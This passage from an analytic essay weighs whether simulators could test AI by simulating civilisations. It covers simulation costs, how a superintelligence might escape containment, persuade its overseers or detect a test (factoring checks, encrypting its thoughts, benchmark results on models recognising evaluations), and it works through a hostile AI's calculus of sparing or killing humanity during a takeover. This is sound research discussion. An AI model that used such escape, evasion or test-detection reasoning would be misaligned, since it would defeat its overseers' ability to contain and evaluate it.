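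Storing the visible universe down to the Planck length, about 10^-33 centimetres, would take some 10^30 times more energy than the universe contains. Storing the Earth at that resolution would take about 10^75 bits and roughly as much energy as pulling the Milky Way apart. The simulators would need a similar amount of energy again for every time step.

Vazza also considers a coarser simulation of Earth, just detailed enough for the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded. Neutrinos pass straight through the planet, so he applies this resolution to its interior too. Storage then takes about 10^51 bits, and the energy required falls to what the Sun radiates in two minutes. But the simulation has to update more than 10^31 times for each simulated second. On a black hole, which Vazza takes as the fastest possible computer, one simulated second would take 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or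 about 1.3 million years, although the paper gives 14 million.

His estimate depends heavily on the time step he chooses. If the simulators update only once every 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, he estimates that each simulated second would take between 40 and 10,000 seconds to compute. The simulation would still need enormous power, up to that of a bright quasar.

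The calculation assumes that base reality has the same physics as our world. Vazza relaxes this assumption by generating a million imaginary universes with different values for constants such as the speed of light, and finds combinations that would make it feasible to simulate Earth at low resolution. He thinks we can't use physics to learn anything about a base reality with entirely different laws.

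Even if base reality has our physics, the heat limit doesn't rule out simulating only brains. If each of the 2 × 10^35 operations in the full-population century erases one bit at room temperature, the minimum energy is about 5 × 10^14 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in six days. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the station needs about 16 years. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, but six days of the station's output is so much less than the energy of a galaxy that the choice of what to simulate affects the energy needed much more than the machine's efficiency does.

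### Filling in detail only where someone looks

In Bostrom's version, the simulators leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in small details when somebody is about to observe them, rather than computing every particle. They can predict these observations because they have access to everyone's brain. In his FAQ, Bostrom names Vazza's paper as an example of a critique that misses the point.

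In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on the paper, Edge and Brown (2026) make the same complaint. They argue that Vazza calculated what it would take to simulate a physical world, when the simulators need only produce the experiences of the people in it. Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stood by his result, and joked that the two sides could go on for ever telling each other they had missed the point.

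Vazza briefly discusses simulating only brains. He concedes that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating a single brain and feeding it a hallucination. But he argues that if there are many people, their experiences have to agree, so the simulators need a consistent model of the world. Once people do experiments, he says, this model has to grow to cover the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts the model would grow this much but doesn't show it.

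They are right, and Vazza's own example of neutrinos shows why. The simulators only need to give the detector's sensors plausible readings that fit the accepted theory and the records of other detectors, without simulating a neutrino's path through the Earth. Physicists already generate artificial detector data on ordinary computers to test their analysis methods. The simulators must keep the records consistent, but that is a much smaller task than simulating the planet's interior.

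*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She asks what program could identify conscious beings, work out what they are about to look at, and fill it in quickly without a visible inconsistency. She also points out that small-scale physics affects large-scale events. Climate models, for example, can't resolve processes smaller than tens of kilometres, so scientists have to approximate them.

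Bostrom answers that superintelligent AI would invent the details and repair any inconsistencies. Simulators studying their rivals could rely on this, because they already have a superintelligence. Simulators still deciding whether to release one would have to either trust the system they want to test or manage with ordinary software, in which case they would probably compute more of the physical world to be safe. They could still rewind after a mistake or edit someone's memories, but editing the memories of a person at an AI laboratory might affect the result.

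### Whether undecidable physics rules out simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. Their argument begins with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent system of rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues argue that a computable theory of quantum gravity would be such a system, so it would miss some physical truths. They propose that nature also contains something non-algorithmic, which no step-by-step procedure can reproduce. Since they take every simulation to be an algorithm, they conclude that our universe can't be one.

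Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. No procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But a computer can always work out the next step, so it can run the game for as long as anyone likes.

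Redden argues that ruling out simulation would require showing that nature solves an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next. Nobody has found a process that does this. Faizal and colleagues cite several undecidable questions in physics, such as whether a material has an energy gap above its lowest state. But the undecidability proof for that question concerns the limit of an infinitely large material, and simulators only need to handle the finite samples in laboratories.

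Even if quantum gravity had non-algorithmic content, this would not stop simulators who supply detail only where someone looks. They would need to produce only the measurements that people make, and a computer can print any finite list of measurements. They would have a problem if human understanding goes beyond computation, as John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued in work that Faizal and colleagues draw on. In that case, ordinary computers couldn't reproduce human thought, and Bostrom's assumption about brains would fail. This claim is much more disputed than Gödel's theorem. Even if it is true, the simulators might be able to build machines that use the same non-algorithmic physics as brains.

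### Coarse models with nobody in them

The harder problem for the AI-testing argument is that the simulators may not need detailed people. Engineers simulate a car crash by dividing the car's body into small pieces and giving each piece the measured stiffness of its material. This produces a useful prediction with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to simulate every atom. Someone who only wants to know what AI a civilisation builds could similarly simulate simplified versions of its laboratories, governments and investors.

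Suppose a model has 10,000 such actors, each making one decision a day for a century, and each decision takes 10^12 operations. The total is about 4 × 10^20 operations, which one of Drexler's cubes would finish in less than half a second. The table compares this total with those for the more detailed options, excluding the operations needed to simulate the simulated world's own computers.

| What the simulators compute | Size of the task | Conscious people at any one time |
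|---|---|---|
| The Earth down to the Planck length | 10^75 bits to store | Billions |
| The Earth at the resolution of Vazza's neutrinos | 10^51 bits, updated over 10^31 times per simulated second | Billions |
| A century of 5.5 billion brains | 2 × 10^35 operations | 5.5 billion |
| A century of a thousand brains | 3 × 10^28 operations | A thousand |
| A century of 10,000 simplified actors | 4 × 10^20 operations | Probably none |

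Turchin and colleagues expect the simulations that need the least computing power to be the most common. They compare this with nuclear explosions, which most people have seen only on film. By their rule, coarse models should be by far the most common kind of AI test. But if these models contain no conscious people, we aren't in one, however many there are. Yampolskiy has suggested that consciousness may be a general side effect of computation, in which case the simplified actors might feel something. Even so, it is hard to see how a program that makes one decision a day could have experiences like ours.

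Simulations with a few detailed people help the argument less than their low computing requirements suggest. Simulators can run 5.5 billion conscious people for a century with 2 × 10^35 operations, whether those people share one world or live in 5.5 million separate worlds of a thousand. If the simulators use small worlds to reduce their total computation, they simulate far fewer people. Even if one civilisation in a hundred runs a million thousand-person tests, only about 0.2% of people at our stage are simulated.

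In these simulations, the conscious people are the ones whose decisions affect AI. A bus driver who is conscious all day can therefore be fairly sure that she isn't in such a simulation. Bostrom suggests that simulators might fully simulate minor characters while they interact with a key person, but that would give her only a few minutes of experience at a time.

### Whether coarse models can predict people

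A defender of the argument can reply that a simulation must model brains in detail to produce realistic decisions, because people are less predictable than materials such as steel. On this view, if the future of AI depends on the judgement of a few people, a coarse model would miss what matters most.

A coarse model is enough if the simulators want only frequencies. Suppose a board of directors will vote on whether to release a dangerous system, and similar boards vote yes 30% of the time. The model can use a random number to make the board vote yes in 30% of runs. It won't predict any particular vote, but over thousands of runs it will give the right share of disasters.

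There may also be shortcuts to simulating individual behaviour. Edge and Brown cite research by Markus Meister and Jieyu Zheng that puts human information throughput at about ten bits per second. They use it to argue that experience may take little computation, which is doubtful, because the brain may still need 10^16 operations per second to produce those ten bits. The figure is better evidence that coarse models could work, since predicting ten bits might not require reproducing all the brain activity that produces them. Language models, for example, already imitate human conversation without copying anyone's brain.

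But developers trained those models on a vast record of what real people had written, and the simulators need a similar source for their 30%. Hossenfelder makes the same point about climate models, whose approximations work only because scientists can check them against observations. Nobody can observe how a species behaves just before it builds its first superintelligence until some species reaches that point. The simulators could study their own history, but if they are testing before release, they haven't reached that point either, and their history may be a poor guide to aliens. They may need detailed simulations of people to calibrate the coarse ones.

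This is the best reason to expect conscious people in AI tests, although it also limits how many there would be. A thousand detailed worlds would let the simulators estimate how often an outcome occurs to within about three percentage points, which is probably accurate enough for a coarse model. If one civilisation in a hundred ran that many, most people at our stage would be simulated, but not if each of those civilisations ran only ten.

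The simulators could also calibrate with short scenes instead of whole worlds. Simulating twelve board members in a four-hour meeting takes about 2 × 10^21 operations. Repeating the meeting a million times, with small variations, would still take fewer operations than simulating a thousand people for a century. The million meetings would contain about 5,500 years of human experience, compared with 550 billion years in a real century with 5.5 billion people. The simulators would have to invent convincing memories for the board members or copy them from a longer simulation, which could supply memories for a great many meetings.

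### What simulators can learn from a chaotic history

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they change everything. If the difference between two histories doubles at a steady rate, the time until it becomes important is

T = τ · log2(D / d)

where d is the initial difference, D is the size at which it matters, and τ is the doubling time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that τ is one month and the simulators know the starting state so well that D is 10^20 times as large as d. Their simulation stays close to the real history for about 66 months, or five and a half years. Squaring that ratio to 10^40 only extends this to eleven years.

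Even a very detailed simulation, started from a good reconstruction of 1950, would show only one possible continuation, so the simulators could not learn from it which AI the real planet goes on to build. By running many simulations, they could learn only how often different outcomes occur. That is enough to survey possible rivals, but simulators deciding whether to release their own AI still have to judge a single case.

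Chaos also reduces the computation a simulation needs, which partly answers Hossenfelder. A thunderstorm might delay a flight and change who founds an AI company, so small-scale physics does affect history. But if the simulators only want to know how often different outcomes occur, they can invent the thunderstorm instead of calculating it from the movement of air molecules, as long as simulated storms are about as common and severe as real ones. They have to know how common real storms are, so this shortcut depends on calibration too.

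### Concentrating runs on turning points

Simulators can study rare outcomes with much less computation if they concentrate their runs on turning points, as in importance sampling. Suppose a civilisation gets a good superintelligence only if it passes three turning points, with a one-in-ten chance at each, so that one world in a thousand succeeds. Without concentrating their runs, the simulators would have to start 100,000 worlds to see 100 successes. Even if they stopped each world when it failed, they would run 100,000 stretches of history up to the first turning point, 10,000 from the first to the second and 1,000 from the second to the third, or 111,000 stretches in all.

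With a method called splitting, the simulators start only 1,000 worlds. About 100 pass the first turning point. The simulators make ten copies of each, with small random differences, and run the resulting 1,000 worlds to the second turning point. They repeat this once more and end with about 100 successes after simulating only 3,000 stretches. To correct for the copying, they divide each world's weight by ten whenever they copy it, so the 100 successes count as one success in 1,000 original worlds. Many of these successes share a past, so they provide less information than 100 independent ones.

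Splitting removes about 97% of the simulated history, almost all of it from the early stretches. The simulation therefore contains fewer people overall, and a larger share of them live near the decisive moments.

The simulators can also choose how many times to run each kind of situation. The standard deviation of an outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a coin toss and about 0.1 for a 1% outcome. If both situations are equally common and take the same computing power to run, it is most efficient to run the coin toss about five times as often. If we lived in such a programme, the excess of close calls would be modest and hard to detect from inside a single history.

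To use either method, the simulators have to know roughly where the turning points are. They could run millions of coarse simulations to find the moments when the outcome is most uncertain, then simulate people in detail only at those moments. Those people might remember childhoods that nobody had simulated, so our memories can't show that we aren't among them. But most people spend most of their lives far from any decision about AI, and simulators trying to save computation would have little reason to include an uneventful afternoon in the life of someone with no influence on those decisions.

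## Whether a superintelligence could be contained and deceived inside a simulation

Simulators who end a run before a superintelligence appears never see the result they wanted. If they let the run continue, they need more computing power and must prevent a mind that may be cleverer than they are from escaping or discovering that it is in a simulation.

### When to end the run

Simulators can still learn a good deal from the early stop that Miller and Turchin favour. If the simulators freeze the world when a laboratory is about to switch on its final system, they have a complete copy of the system's program, which they can study without running it. That may be enough for a mature superintelligence that wants to survey its potential rivals, because it could perhaps work out a new superintelligence's goals from its program. An early stop is less useful to a civilisation that hasn't released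 its own AI. It ran the simulation because it couldn't predict an AI's behaviour from its program, and stopping early leaves it with another program it can't interpret.

Turchin and colleagues expect the simulation to end shortly after the superintelligence appears, before its own simulations overload the host computer. If each superintelligence ran a thousand simulations, and every simulated civilisation built another superintelligence that did the same, the third generation would contain a billion worlds.

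If the simulators end the run once the AI starts its own simulations, they may have little time to observe it. Turchin and colleagues also point out that a self-improving AI needs to check that each new version of itself is safe, and that simulated worlds may be a good way to do this. Its first simulations could therefore start almost at once. It is also unclear what counts as a simulation, since an AI that predicts a government's decisions by modelling its ministers in detail is already running a small one. An AI that guesses the rule can also postpone its simulations to keep the run going.

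The demand for computing power is less of a threat than it looks, because a simulated computer can do no more work than the real computer that runs it. When demand rises, the simulators can run the simulated world more slowly. Nobody inside would notice, since their thoughts would slow down too. If the host computer performs 10^30 operations per second and each simulated second needs 10^33, an hour inside takes about six weeks outside. A superintelligence cataloguing its rivals could probably accept that delay, but it may be too long for a civilisation that has to release its AI by a set date.

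### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a 2009 talk, David Chalmers presented the idea of a "leakproof singularity", a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines that would take place inside a virtual world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on the talk, lists his conditions: AI is created in simulated worlds, there are no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), no external input is let in, and the process goes slowly. He developed the idea in *The Singularity* (2010) and concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, "or at least pointless".

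Simulators have no reason to run a simulated world they learn nothing from. Once they watch it, information has passed from that world into theirs and may affect what they do. They can also release the AI by connecting it to their networks or giving it a body, so it doesn't have to break the software if it can persuade them to let it out. If it can talk to them, it can promise to cure diseases and end poverty, and remind them how many people will die while they hesitate. Even if it can't, an AI that has read their books can work out their psychology and behave in whatever way will make them release it.

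The simulators must therefore keep information from getting in as well. They can refuse to talk to the AI and withhold their books, but it may still infer something about them from how they designed its world. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might even plan its escape merely because designers might exist. In his view, a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will. He still recommends virtual worlds for early, less capable systems, because keeping them there is safer than giving them bodies.

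A civilisation test makes it especially hard to keep information out of the simulation. The inhabitants of Cannell's simbox know nothing about computers, but a civilisation that builds AI has to know a great deal about them. If the simulators based the world on their own history, its libraries are also full of books by people much like the simulators, which reveal more about them than books by an invented species would.

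Chalmers is right that any useful test leaks information, but the danger depends on how much gets out and what the simulators do with it. Suppose a program sorts each finished run into one of a thousand types of superintelligence, and the simulators see only the type. They receive about ten bits per run, too little to describe a cure or win anyone's sympathy. If they only want to count how often each type occurs, they also have no need to release the AI, whatever they learn. In a design test, a single bit can be dangerous. If that bit means "safe", the simulators release the AI, so it only has to behave well until then.

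Yampolskiy argues that nobody should ever release a confined AI, even one that seems benign. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks someone will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign. If Yampolskiy is right, a design test can show that an AI is dangerous but can never justify releasing it.

Chalmers also suggests that if we are simulated, our world is probably one of billions running unattended in the background. An AI in such a world would have nobody to persuade, so to escape it would have to exploit a flaw in the software, and automatic sorting doesn't prevent that. Simulators who save computing power by running the inhabitants' programs directly on their own hardware would make such flaws easier to reach.

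The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run that produces a superintelligence has a one-in-10,000 chance of letting it escape, and the runs are independent, 3,000 such runs have about a 26% chance of at least one escape. The total risk of escape over the three million runs of a very strict design test stays below 1% only if the risk per run is below about one in 300 million.

This is a serious problem for the AI-testing argument, which depends on a large number of runs. A civilisation afraid to release one superintelligence would have to run superintelligences on its own computers thousands or millions of times, trusting its containment every time. If it trusted its containment that much, it might be content to keep its own AI confined and use it there.

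### Yudkowsky's story about a slow and stupid simulator

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* describes an escape from the point of view of the people inside a simulation. Their average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, in a pattern timed for observers on Earth. Over a month and a half the changes transmit about four million bits, and ten years later a second batch arrives. Scientists discover that each batch is a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. By the third picture they understand much of its physics.

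Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". People conclude that the creatures aren't very bright and that our universe is running on one of their computers. Humanity pretends to be stupid too, studies the creatures' psychology, and persuades them to give it access to their Internet. It then tricks one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive by post, which produces the first of a series of tiny machines. From the first conversation to the escape, three days pass for the creatures and half a billion years for humanity.

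That is a ratio of about 60 billion to one. At that ratio, the ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second outside, and the million years humanity waits for the creatures to explain how to reply last less than nine minutes.

The humans in the story are much faster and cleverer than their simulators. The simulators also make mistakes that Chalmers's rules would forbid, since they send information in, hold conversations with the humans, and connect the simulation to their network. They never pause the simulation to read the humans' thoughts, and they never slow it down, though they could at any time. The story is a good warning to people who plan to confine an AI and talk to it, but it doesn't show that a simulated mind could escape from someone who avoided these mistakes.

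Yudkowsky argues that a bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen bits could in principle single out one possibility in a million. He thinks even Einstein used evidence far less efficiently than this limit allows. If he is right, a superintelligence might learn a lot about the designers of a simulated world from its small quirks. But the quirks have to depend on what the designers are like. Even a superintelligence could learn nothing about them from a star that would look the same whoever ran the simulation.

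The speed gap in a civilisation test could be larger than in Yudkowsky's story. Bostrom's planet-mass computer could run the brains of 5.5 billion people for a century in about a fifth of a microsecond, a speed-up some 260,000 times greater than the one in the story. No biological supervisor could follow that as it happened. The simulators would have to stop the run and read the records, or rely on an AI as fast as the AIs they were watching.

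Miller and Turchin's simulator is a superintelligent AI that can supervise the simulation. It is probably also more intelligent than the AI being tested, at least at first, so the tested AI has neither of the advantages that the simulated people have in Yudkowsky's story. The simulators who most need a test are civilisations that haven't yet released a superintelligence. Containment is hardest for them because they have no such supervisor, unless they rely on the system they built the simulation to test.

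### How an AI might recognise a human test

Some AI researchers have proposed training an AI in a small simulation, moving it to a larger one, and repeating this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI would see through the deception.

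The main reason is that the real world contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist. An AI that grows up inside the computer game *Minecraft* finds nothing there that could plausibly have produced it. An AI in our world finds evolved primates who build computers, and far more computing power than it needs to run.

The real world also responds to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. Suppose the AI makes a superintelligent trade on the stock market, and people respond with a billion trades over the next day. The AI's operators could easily generate a billion dumb trades, but they would struggle to fake a billion intelligent reactions.

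Physics is another clue, because the laws of our world are simple and apply to the AI as well as its surroundings, whereas a game has many arbitrary rules and an AI added from outside. Chalmers describes a simulation that also adds its minds from outside, with one process simulating a simple physical world and another running the minds. This saves computing power, but the inhabitants would probably find no brains behind their own thoughts, and he expects them to conclude that mind and matter are separate.

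Soares has also described how an AI could check whether the computing power around it is real. It could use that power to find the prime factors of a very large number, which is extremely hard, and then easily check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Operators who lacked the computing power would have to alter the AI's mind so that it falsely remembered a successful check. The AI could guard against this by making its later plans depend on the factors, so that the plans would go wrong if the factors were false.

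Soares accepts that operators could in principle fake every check. But he argues that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to do so could use that knowledge to build a trustworthy AI, and would have no need to deceive it. This is a strong objection to a design test that depends on editing the AI's beliefs. It may be slightly overstated, because finding where a mind stores its memory of one calculation could be easier than finding out everything it wants.

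AI models already recognise many of their tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted. They are also weak evidence that an AI could recognise a simulated universe. The models had to distinguish short, artificial tests from ordinary use, but an AI that has spent its whole existence in one simulated universe has no real one to compare it with.

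### Simulators with far greater resources

The signs that *If Anyone Builds It* describes would reveal most simulations that humans could build. They would be much less useful for detecting a civilisation test, in which the simulated inhabitants build the AI themselves. The simulated world has to contain laboratories, chip factories and a history that leads to the AI, so it explains the AI's origin as well as the real world would. If the simulators run everyone's brain in detail, a billion intelligent people will also respond to the AI's trades.

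In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* grants that a superintelligence might worry a little about more advanced beings outside our universe, but argues that the AI would still have no particular reason to think those beings cared how it treated us. The argument is about what an uncertain AI would do, and it doesn't depend on the AI being able to detect such beings.

One reader of Soares's argument objected that even an enormous simulation could be feasible. He estimated that simulating a region 100 million light years across for 100 million years, with ten times the resources of the real thing, would use only about one part in 10^15 of the space and time that our own civilisation might eventually have. If the AI factored a large number, simulators with such resources could do the calculation and give it the correct factors, so they wouldn't have to edit its memory afterwards.

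A superintelligence is most likely to detect simulations that save computation by leaving out detail. The simulators only have to convince people until the superintelligence appears, but then they have to convince a mind that can compare millions of details. If they simulate a thousand decision-makers in detail and everyone else crudely, the AI may notice that most of the people it deals with are strangely simple.

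The superintelligence will also use far more computing power. Suppose the simulated world has ten million AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and the superintelligence builds a thousand times as many. If it checks the chips' results, the simulators must actually perform 10^25 operations per second, a million times what they need to simulate a thousand brains. If they already simulate 5.5 billion brains in detail, the same chips add less than a fifth to the total. Simulators who model only a few people in detail therefore face the largest relative increase when the AI arrives, which gives them a strong reason to stop the simulation early.

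The simulators could rewind the run whenever they knew the AI had found a flaw, but a clever AI might hide the discovery, as humanity does in Yudkowsky's story. Soares suggests that it might even learn to encrypt its thoughts so that its operators could no longer read them. Simulators who can see the whole simulated world should find encryption less of an obstacle, because the key has to be somewhere in that world. They would still have to recognise the key, though, and an AI smarter than they are could make that very difficult.

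A census can work even if the AI suspects that its world is simulated, as long as it is no more suspicious than its counterpart in base reality would be. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, one reader pointed out that influential people in unsimulated civilisations may also suspect, reasonably but wrongly, that they are simulated, and that this may affect the AI they build. An accurate simulation should therefore reproduce their suspicion.

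A design test must meet a higher standard, because the simulators want to know how the AI will behave after its release. By then it will have learned that its former world was a test and that its makers deceived it. *The Reverse Basilisk* points out that an AI that knows it has been in one simulation has much stronger reason than we do to suspect it is in another. The simulators could stage a false release and watch what the AI does, but it would then have the same reason to doubt the real release.

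## Whether a superintelligence would spare humanity in case it is being tested

An AI that can never rule out that it is being tested has a selfish reason to treat its makers well. Some writers on AI risk hope to use this as a last defence. If developers fail to align a superintelligence and it seizes control, it might still leave people alive in case an observer will reward it for doing so. The defence could work even if our world is not a simulation, since it depends only on what the AI believes.

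### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

Rolf Nelson set out the idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He asked what a person alive then could do to deter a hostile AI in 2040, and compared two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn Earth into computers.

Nelson responded by publicly promising that if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it around 2050 to create a copy of the hostile AI that might have existed. The copy will have the same beliefs and observations as the original, and it will run until it has to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it attacks, Nelson will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it finish. If the hostile AI arrives instead, it will have read this promise on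 the internet and will be unable to tell whether it is the original or the copy.

He added a second promise in case the first was badly designed. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one in 2007.

The calculation is a convenient example because its answer is the same inside a simulation as outside. An AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) reports a similar objection from Donald Hobson. If an AI values only what happens in the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it will act as if its world is real even when it suspects otherwise. To influence such an AI, simulators have to offer it something outside the simulation.

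The philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case with a human villain in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with this. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), from a blog that supported deterring AIs this way, expresses doubt that Elga would give in himself.

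The blog also lists six ways the strategy could fail:

- The AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations.
- It might reason badly and reject the simulation hypothesis.
- Its makers might program it to assume that its world is real.
- It might evolve the same assumption because it is useful.
- It might create many simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a refusal to let anyone manipulate it.

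The blog's verdict was that the strategy would probably fail but might be worth trying, given what is at stake.

### Anthropic capture and Turchin's message

Nelson relied on one person's promise, but what Bostrom called anthropic capture doesn't require a promise. An AI that takes the simulation argument seriously could arrive at the same doubt by itself.

Turchin argues that Nelson's promise is weak because a hostile AI may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it, or that the friendly AI could model the hostile one. He therefore relies on any benevolent superintelligence anywhere in the universe, and addresses his text to future AIs. He asks benevolent AIs to simulate very large numbers of hostile ones and punish those that do not behave benevolently. If the two sides compete to run more simulations, he expects the benevolent side to win, because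 human welfare is its main goal, while a hostile AI gives up very little by sparing people.

He also asks the hostile AI to do more than let humanity survive. It should imitate a fully benevolent AI, using perhaps a millionth of its resources. For an AI that controls a galaxy, he estimates this as the energy of 100,000 stars.

Turchin advises developers to announce that they will test every AI inside a randomly chosen number of nested simulations, either two or three. An AI that seems to come from a Chinese laboratory might then be an American AI in a simulated China. An AI that broke out of one simulation could not know whether somebody was watching it from the next.

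### When sparing humanity pays

Whether a selfish AI should spare humanity depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that it is in a test that rewards sparing humanity.
- q is the probability that it is in a test that rewards the opposite.
- v is the value of the reward to the AI.
- c is the cost of sparing humanity.

If the rewards in the two kinds of test are equally large, the AI should spare humanity when

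(p − q)·v > c

A 2024 example on LessWrong sets c at Earth's share of sunlight, on the assumption that the AI wants to collect the Sun's entire output and has to leave a gap for us. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, 6,371 kilometres. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is about 149.6 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

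πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

If the reward is worth as much to the AI as the Sun's whole output, v is 1, and the AI should spare us if p exceeds q by more than one in 2.2 billion. Turchin estimates p at 0.5%, which he considers a minimum. He multiplies a 50% probability that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% probability that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% probability that the main question is whether it harms its creators. These probabilities are guesses, but even if his estimate is a million times too high, p is still about ten times the required difference, provided q is negligible.

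A smaller reward makes the condition much harder to meet. If the simulators offer the AI ten planets that each receive as much sunlight as Earth, v is only ten times c, and p must exceed q by more than 10 percentage points. This condition is slightly too strict, because an AI that cares only about base reality loses nothing it values by sparing simulated people. If q is zero and the AI is either in base reality or in a test with a ten-planet reward, it should spare us when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

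Another difficulty is that an AI may ignore one-in-a-billion chances of large rewards, since anyone could otherwise control it by inventing a generous enough simulator. Turchin replies that the probability of being in a simulation is not tiny. That may be true, but the AI also has to believe that the simulation is a test and that the testers will reward mercy.

### Many possible tests

An AI has no direct knowledge of what its simulators want. In the discussion of Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a reader pointed out that a "dark lord of the matrix" might destroy the AI for failing to devote all its resources to cheesecakes. If every possible demand is as likely as its opposite, the AI has no reason to care whether it is being tested.

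The best reply is that people who build an AI have an obvious reason to test whether it will kill them, but not whether it values cheesecakes. A test that rewards an AI for killing its makers is much harder to explain. Turchin points out that a self-improving AI has the same reason as human builders to test its successors for loyalty.

A simulator might, though, want a ruthless ally for a war, or an agent that pursues its assigned goal whatever stands in the way. The economist James Miller, who later wrote *Our Reality* with Turchin, suggested in the 2012 discussion that alien superintelligences might distrust an AI that had destroyed its makers. Another reader said the aliens might also distrust humans, who breed animals and eat them. Yudkowsky answered that killing humans in revenge would then show that an AI was trustworthy.

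Turchin adds that an AI that spares humanity can change its mind later, whereas killing everybody is irreversible. This is a good reason for the AI to wait if it loses little by waiting. The same reasoning supports killing people later, once the AI has learned more about its situation.

Many simulations would not affect the decision either way, and so add nothing to p or q. In Miller and Turchin's census, for example, the simulation ends once the AI has taken control, and the simulator has no reason to reward anybody. The reply about loyalty therefore makes it plausible that p is greater than q, but it does not show by how much, and the difference must be larger the more the AI would give up by sparing humanity.

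### The risk of leaving people alive

Earth's share of sunlight is a fair estimate of c only if the AI is already secure. During a takeover, people can cut its power, bomb its data centres or build a rival. If leaving them alive adds even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI loses the Sun's whole output, the expected loss is over 2,000 times Earth's share of sunlight. If p − q is Turchin's 0.5% and v is 1, the AI should accept an added risk of up to 0.5%. If the reward is only ten planets, it should accept almost no added risk.

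Turchin argues that an AI has little reason to kill everyone for its own safety. As long as it depends on human-run power stations and factories, killing their operators would kill the AI too. Once it no longer needs them, for instance by running on a cloud of tiny machines in the ocean, people can no longer hurt it. He thinks the period in which the AI is independent but still vulnerable is very short and may not exist. This conclusion depends heavily on the tiny machines, because an AI with ordinary robot factories could be independent of people for years and still have good reason to fear a nuclear attack.

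A superintelligence might also kill a large part of humanity without wanting to kill everyone. If the quickest route to power includes destroying one country, a distant prospect of ten planets is unlikely to stop it.

### Threats and rewards

In the 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky objected that a threat to punish a simulated AI is blackmail, and that a sufficiently rational AI would ignore it. If AIs never change their behaviour in response to such threats, simulators gain nothing by threatening them and will not spend resources on the simulations. But an AI that does respond gives simulators a reason to threaten it.

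A reader asked what would happen if the blackmailer reasoned the same way and resolved to carry out the threat whether or not it worked. The result could be a world full of threats that nobody obeys. Yudkowsky thought wise agents would ignore this commitment as well, and that blackmailers who foresaw this would not bother.

His objection is strong against Nelson and Turchin, who both want simulators to punish AIs to influence other AIs. It is much weaker against an ordinary safety test. Developers who want to know whether their AI is dangerous will test it regardless of how it responds to threats, and will release it only if it passes. Even an AI that never gives in to blackmail therefore has to behave well to be released.

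### Matolcsi's offer of ten planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to avoid the problem by offering the AI a reward. He assumes that some human civilisations align their superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe. These civilisations then use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies like ours, wait for an unaligned AI to take over, and watch what it does.

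To earn the reward, the AI has to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave people otherwise unharmed, and change its own code so that it and its successors will let humanity live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to have a good chance of recognising a simulation. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in base reality. If it harms people or starts investigating whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

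Matolcsi also published the terms he would offer, so that a future AI can read them. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking power, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. He would add ten more planets if it improved Earth in ways its inhabitants do not really object to.

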